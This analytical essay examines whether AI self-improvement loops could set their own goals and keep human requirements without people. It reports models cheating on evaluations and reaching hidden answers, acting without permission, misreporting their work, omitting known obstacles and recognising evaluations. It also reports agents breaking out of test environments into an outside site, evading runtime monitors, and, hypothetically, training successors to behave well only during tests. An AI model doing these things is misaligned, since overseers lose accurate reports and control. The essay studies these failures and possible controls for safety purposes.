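The AI companies' own reports suggest that people still choose nearly all the goals. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, someone else has already defined the task. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

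Agents nevertheless do a large amount of the work. Before June, OpenAI's research agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person did. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Only interventions that corrected the agent's understanding of the goal would be requirements work, and OpenAI doesn't separate these from interventions that corrected its method.

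OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence about who makes the plans, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. Agents already pass some goals to other agents, though the first request comes from a researcher. OpenAI's counts include subagents, which agents create to do parts of their tasks, much as the essay's programs request other programs.

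Anthropic published a comparable figure later that month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of its AI research and development AI performs. The company used a scale from 0 to 5 that the research organisation Epoch AI had proposed in June, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging*, gives the results for August. The top three levels differ in who supplies the task:

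| Level | What the AI does | Who supplies the task | Share of Anthropic's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task, under close direction | A person | Over 90% together with level 4 |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task from beginning to end, under supervision | A person, in a high-level request | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| 5, "autonomous" | Finds the problem, decides what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys the solution | The AI | None |

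The rapid rise to 26 per cent measures how much of the method people have handed over to Claude. Level 4 work starts from a person's request by definition, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that Claude was choosing the goals. Only level 5 work would show that, and Anthropic found none. The company based the figures on its own internal records, such as messages between staff.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more independent estimate in November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence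 interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted researchers who remained in control.

This counts against a strong form of the bottleneck argument. The pace roughly doubled while people were still setting the goals, so their requirements work did not hold progress to its old speed. The result is consistent with the weaker claim that people will become the limit later, as in the fifth round of the table above. The benchmark scores also measure progress only towards goals already expressed as numbers, where requirements work should matter least.

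METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but it also says that most of the evidence most important to its conclusions was redacted by Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, notes that the redactions include the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether METR considered the time people spend choosing goals. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. In the same reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

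In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but overall progress had sped up far less. People may overestimate their own gains, experiments still have to wait for computing power, and faster coding may leave people with more decisions to make. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

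Outside the companies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this would happen, but they suggest that a question and the skill to run the experiments are sometimes not enough to produce acceptable research.

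### Choices without a ready-made measure

Epoch AI's proposal divides AI research into six phases and more than 60 tasks. Every phase includes some work that has no obvious measure, although the balance varies:

| Phase | Ready-made measure | No ready-made measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Computing budget used | Which problems matter and which projects to drop |
| Design | Estimated cost of an experiment | Which ideas are worth testing and what a new benchmark should reward |
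| Build | Tests passed, running time | Whether the training data show the behaviour people want |
| Run | Time lost to crashes, share of chips in use | Whether an odd result is worth stopping a run for |
| Analyse | Benchmark scores | Which results to trust |
| Communicate | Hardly any | What colleagues, managers and the public need to know |

Epoch AI warns that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Something similar could happen in the loop itself, since agents can work through the middle column with little help and people will spend more of their time on the last column. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* already considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

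Models are getting better at some of the judgement that the last column requires. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers took a wrong turn during an open-ended investigation. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. The selection favoured the models, because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models won only about 20 per cent. In both tests, a person had already set the purpose of the investigation, and the model chose only the next step.

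Choosing a research question may not be requirements work, because a research question is about what is already true rather than what should be. For example, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so an agent can investigate it without a stakeholder.

Choosing one research question over another is partly a forecast. A researcher may expect a new way of cleaning training data to improve the next model more than a new network design would. The results will show whether the forecast was right, so agents can learn from past projects and compete with people on the same terms. Making such forecasts is most of what Anthropic means by research taste. The bottleneck argument exaggerates how much of AI research has to wait for people if all of this forecasting is counted as requirements work.

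The rest of the choice concerns what the research is for, and researchers can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts and forecasts. Suppose two researchers both expect one project to cut the cost of running a model by a tenth, and another to stop the model from deleting users' files, which it now does in one case out of a thousand. If they still disagree about which project to fund, no further experiment on the models will settle it, because they disagree about the requirements, meaning what should be true once people are using the model.

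A larger example is how a company divides its computing power. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing for safety work. The share was about 12 per cent in the part of the research that AI carried out. Agents could estimate what each additional percentage point would achieve, perhaps better than people could. But the right share also depends on how much risk is acceptable in return for faster progress, and many of the people who would bear that risk don't work for the company.

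## What requirements work would need before a self-improvement loop could run without people

A self-improvement loop could divide a company's computing power without a person deciding how. It might use all of it on whatever raised the next model's scores fastest, and the models would probably keep improving for some time. A loop may therefore need much less to run than to keep serving the people it was built for.

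### What a loop needs to run at all

A self-improvement loop needs computing power, systems that can do the engineering, and a way to tell a better model from a worse one. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* argues that a group of automated systems could improve itself towards a specification that people wrote in advance, even if the ultimate goal were only to target online advertisements better. On this view, capability can grow even if the goal is crude, and the loop needs no further requirements work. Claude made its gains on Anthropic's training code in much this way, with every model given the same instructions and checks.

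The view seems right about capability, up to a point. A system that gets better at targeting advertisements has to run experiments quickly and use its chips efficiently, and those skills are useful for almost any goal. But success at even a crude goal has to be hard to fake. Suppose one candidate model solves 60 of 100 test tasks honestly, while another solves 50 honestly and passes 20 more by cheating. A loop that counts passes will select the second model, by 70 to 60, and use it to build the next one. After several rounds, the models may be getting better mainly at cheating.

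Even on this view, people still have to choose the goal, and a loop that improves advertising can't be expected to do anything else they want. The essay also leaves people to specify the AI economy as a whole. To keep serving people without their help, a loop would have to do at least five things that people now do.

### Choosing goals that nobody measures yet

People often want something before they can measure it. A company can't reduce how often its agents delete users' files until someone decides that deletions matter and starts recording them. A loop that optimized only existing measures would not fix the problem, and might make it worse if deleting files sped up the work.

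To test whether a system can identify new requirements, researchers could give it a company's recent complaints, incident reports and research results, all dated after the system's training data ends. The system would list what the next model should do that no current measure covers. Users and other affected people would compare this list with one from the company's staff, without knowing which was which. A year later, the researchers would check which of the listed problems had grown. They would need this later check because plausible proposals are easy to write. They would still need the comparison, because a correct forecast doesn't show which problems deserve the effort.

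Nobody appears to have run such a test. The nearest evidence comes from judgements about whether a model could automate AI research as a whole. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, neither of which directly concerns choosing goals.

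In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement in the company's risk framework. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes this threshold as the capacity to contribute to improving AI systems. A model could contribute a lot by carrying out other people's ideas well, so the rating doesn't show that Astra can decide what to improve. Anthropic's figures for August, which show no work where the AI had chosen the problem, are still the most direct evidence on this condition.

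### Noticing when a measure is met but its purpose is not

Every measure is a proxy, and a system that works hard to raise its score is likely to find ways to do so without improving what the measure is meant to track. At present, people usually notice when a result looks wrong. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on people noticing.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools.

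| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model. A loop that used this measure to choose between models could easily select one that cheats more instead of one that is better at research.

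METR thinks that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some cheating may therefore come from instructions that don't make clear what the model is allowed to do. Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation for the runs in which Sol obtained hidden information about the expected answers, since few people would think a task allowed that.

Researchers could test a system by giving it 200 research tasks, half of them with a deliberately flawed measure that the system could satisfy without achieving the task's stated purpose. The system would pass if it reported nearly all the flaws, including unfamiliar kinds, and wrongly flagged few of the sound measures. The system would also need a checker that didn't share its errors, and a copy of the same model may well share them.

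Planted flaws are useful because a fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's undesirable behaviour was overt enough for people to catch. If future models showed much less of it, METR says it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. With a planted flaw, the researchers at least know where to look. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

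### Carrying requirements through many versions

A requirement can disappear because an agent leaves a line out of a summary, or because training that improves one behaviour weakens another. Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose a loop starts with 200 requirements and each revision keeps 98 per cent of them, independently of the others. The first revision loses only four, which people might not notice. After 30 revisions, the share that remains is

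0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 109 of the 200. To keep 95 per cent through 30 revisions without any correction, each revision would have to keep 99.83 per cent.

Correction changes the result, and how much it changes depends on what the checker compares. Suppose a checker finds half of the missing requirements, and the loop restores them. If the checker compares each version only with the one before, it has a single chance to catch each loss. Each revision then keeps 99 per cent in effect, and about 74 per cent of the requirements remain after 30. If the checker compares every version with the original list, it gets another chance at each revision to catch whatever is still missing. The share present, *p*, then changes at each revision to

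0.98*p* + 0.5 × (1 − 0.98*p*)

which settles at about 98 per cent and stays there however many revisions follow.

| Correction | Requirements left after 30 revisions |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Finds half the losses since the previous version | 74% |
| Finds nine-tenths of the losses since the previous version | 94% |
| Finds half of everything missing from the original list | 98% |

A mediocre checker with the original list of requirements therefore does better than a good one without it. But the loop must not be able to edit the list, because an agent could then remove a requirement from both the list and the model.

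The calculation also assumes that the checker's misses are random. If it can never recognise a particular tenth of the requirements, those will keep disappearing at 2 per cent per revision. After 30 revisions, about 94 per cent of the full list would remain, but nearly half of the unrecognised tenth would be gone. The unrecognised requirements would probably be the hardest to formalise, and they may matter more than the rest.

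A direct test would state a set of requirements once, let a loop produce 30 versions without human correction, and then test for every requirement. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's sequence of models in 2026. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI shelved it in September.

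OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which assess whether a model acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. The commentator Zvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause.

Three versions and a few behaviours are far too few to estimate a retention rate, but they suggest that the same changes can cause both gains and losses. The assumption that losses are independent may therefore be wrong. In each case, people ran the tests and decided which losses they could accept.

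### Staying within granted authority

An agent that builds the next model needs access to training data, computers and tests. If it can also change the tests, it can meet any requirement by making the test easier. The other conditions therefore depend on the loop staying within the authority people gave it.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes writing that authority down as a requirement instead of leaving it scattered across prompts and tool settings. The proposed policy has three tiers, illustrated with an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The last column of the table applies the same tiers to an agent that builds AI models.

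| Tier | Hospital agent | Possible rule for an agent that builds models |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: act without review | Read the patient's chart | Read logs and run small experiments |
| Advisory: propose, then wait for approval | Draft discharge instructions | Propose a large training run |
| Prohibited: never do this, whatever the instructions | Sign the discharge order | Change the tests its successor must pass |

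Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested it on real projects. They also list conditions that rule out using an agent at all, including irreversible or high-stakes actions and outcomes that nobody can verify. Both of these conditions would probably apply to a self-improvement loop without people.

The most relevant evidence from a leading model comes from tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's researchers found that the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. Inaccurate reports are especially damaging in the advisory tier, because the person who approves a proposal often relies on the agent's account of it.

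Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. One reason is that a limit on the agent's authority is itself an obstacle to finishing the task. An agent that stopped at every obstacle would be of little use in a self-improvement loop, so the rule for when to ask a person has to distinguish limits on authority from obstacles the agent may push through.

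A test should put agents in situations where the permitted route is slow or blocked and a forbidden one is easy. An agent passes by stopping and reporting the problem honestly. Even if an agent never exceeds its authority in 1,000 trials, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would do so in less than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases. At that rate, a loop that met 10,000 such cases could still exceed its authority about 30 times. The trials also have to look like real work to the agent, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated.

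Controls outside the model can help, but perhaps less than hoped. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, designed a gate that hands control to a person when a risk index crosses a fixed threshold. They applied it to recorded runs from 208 scenarios in which seven models had faced harmful tasks. The gate raised the refusal rate only for the two models that already refused more than 80 per cent of the time, in one case from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent.

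Their index rises with the number of prompts the agent has sent and with the user's delays, refusals and abandoned exchanges, but none of these inputs measures how dangerous the agent's next action would be. In their example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to respond to a medication prompt instead of the expected five. The index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, just below the 0.6 at which the agent has to act more cautiously. A user who agreed quickly to everything would keep the index low, so the agent could take a dangerous action without having to be more cautious.

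### Revising requirements and knowing who may approve the change

A checker that restored every missing requirement would also restore the ones people had dropped on purpose. The loop therefore has to distinguish requirements that were lost from those that someone with the authority to change them chose to remove.

Suppose a loop keeps users' conversations for a year to train later models. A new law then limits storage to 30 days, some users ask the company never to use their conversations, and a manager on an unrelated project asks to keep the conversations longer. The loop should find every requirement the law affects, take the users' request to someone with the authority to decide it, and turn the manager down. Researchers could test this by introducing such changes while a loop was running. They would count how many affected requirements it found, and how often it accepted a change from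 someone with no right to make it.

Arora and colleagues' policy includes rules for revision, such as version records, acceptance thresholds and a way to return to an earlier version. If the hospital installs a new model, someone has to repeat the tests of its authority and of when it calls a clinician. Clinicians then have to approve the upgrade, and better accuracy alone isn't enough. This is a sensible procedure, though they cite earlier work finding that human oversight often exists in a system's design but not in its use.

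OpenAI revised its requirements in the summer of 2026, after agents in a security evaluation reached outside systems and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs while it set higher safety and security standards for the environment they would run in. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. It later paused training of its most capable systems again after another incident. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after the company cut off the models' internet access.

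These incidents exposed a false domain assumption, that the agents could not get out of their test environments. People then changed the requirements, as they should have. A machine might have noticed the failure sooner, drafted the new requirements and tested them. But its draft would have had no authority until someone entitled to approve it did so. It isn't obvious that the company alone should be entitled to approve changes whose risks fall on outsiders.

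People can delegate some approvals in advance, for example by telling a loop to adopt any new legal limit on storage. But if they told it to change whatever seemed out of date, they could no longer distinguish an approved revision from a requirement that had been lost by accident. This condition therefore seems impossible to meet entirely without people, though a well-designed loop could need their approval less often, perhaps much less.

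### A formal safety specification

One proposal would bind AI systems by proof, so that their safety did not rest on good behaviour in tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components:

- The *world model* describes how the system's environment behaves and how the system could affect it.
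- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The proposal has the same structure as Zave and Jackson's relation. The world model contains the domain assumptions W, the safety specification corresponds to the requirement R, and the verifier shows that R follows from W and the system's behaviour.

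In a self-improvement loop, each new model would need such a guarantee before it could replace the old one. Requirements in the safety specification would no longer disappear at 2 per cent per revision, because the proof would fail if a new model violated one. If the verifier could limit the chance of a violation to one in 1,000 per version, the chance of any violation over 30 versions would be at most 3 per cent. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* counts formal verification among the best protections, in principle, against a self-improving system going wrong.

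The main objection is that the specification and the world model are the hard part. A valid proof about the braking system at Warsaw could still have rested on the false assumption about the landing gear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. For a system that builds other systems, those include the effects of its successors, whose designs don't exist yet.

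Later work on language-model agents gives the objection some support. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and identified specification as the bottleneck. They found no system that gave a formally grounded guarantee for an agent's plan over a whole task, and a self-improvement loop is a much larger undertaking than a single task.

Supporters can reply that a partial specification is still useful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model only as detailed as the specification and setting require. A rule that no agent may change its successor's tests needs a model of who can write to which files, which engineers can build without first defining "harm".

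Partial checks have also reduced unsafe behaviour. In one study of household agents that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, monitoring during operation cut unsafe actions by 65 per cent. But such monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences, and agents can get round them. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues gave the evidence for seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so further studies could produce very different figures.

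An agent in a self-improvement loop could get round the rule about test files in a similar way, by training its successor to recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The rule would still prevent the simplest kind of tampering, and people could add a rule against the new method once they noticed it.
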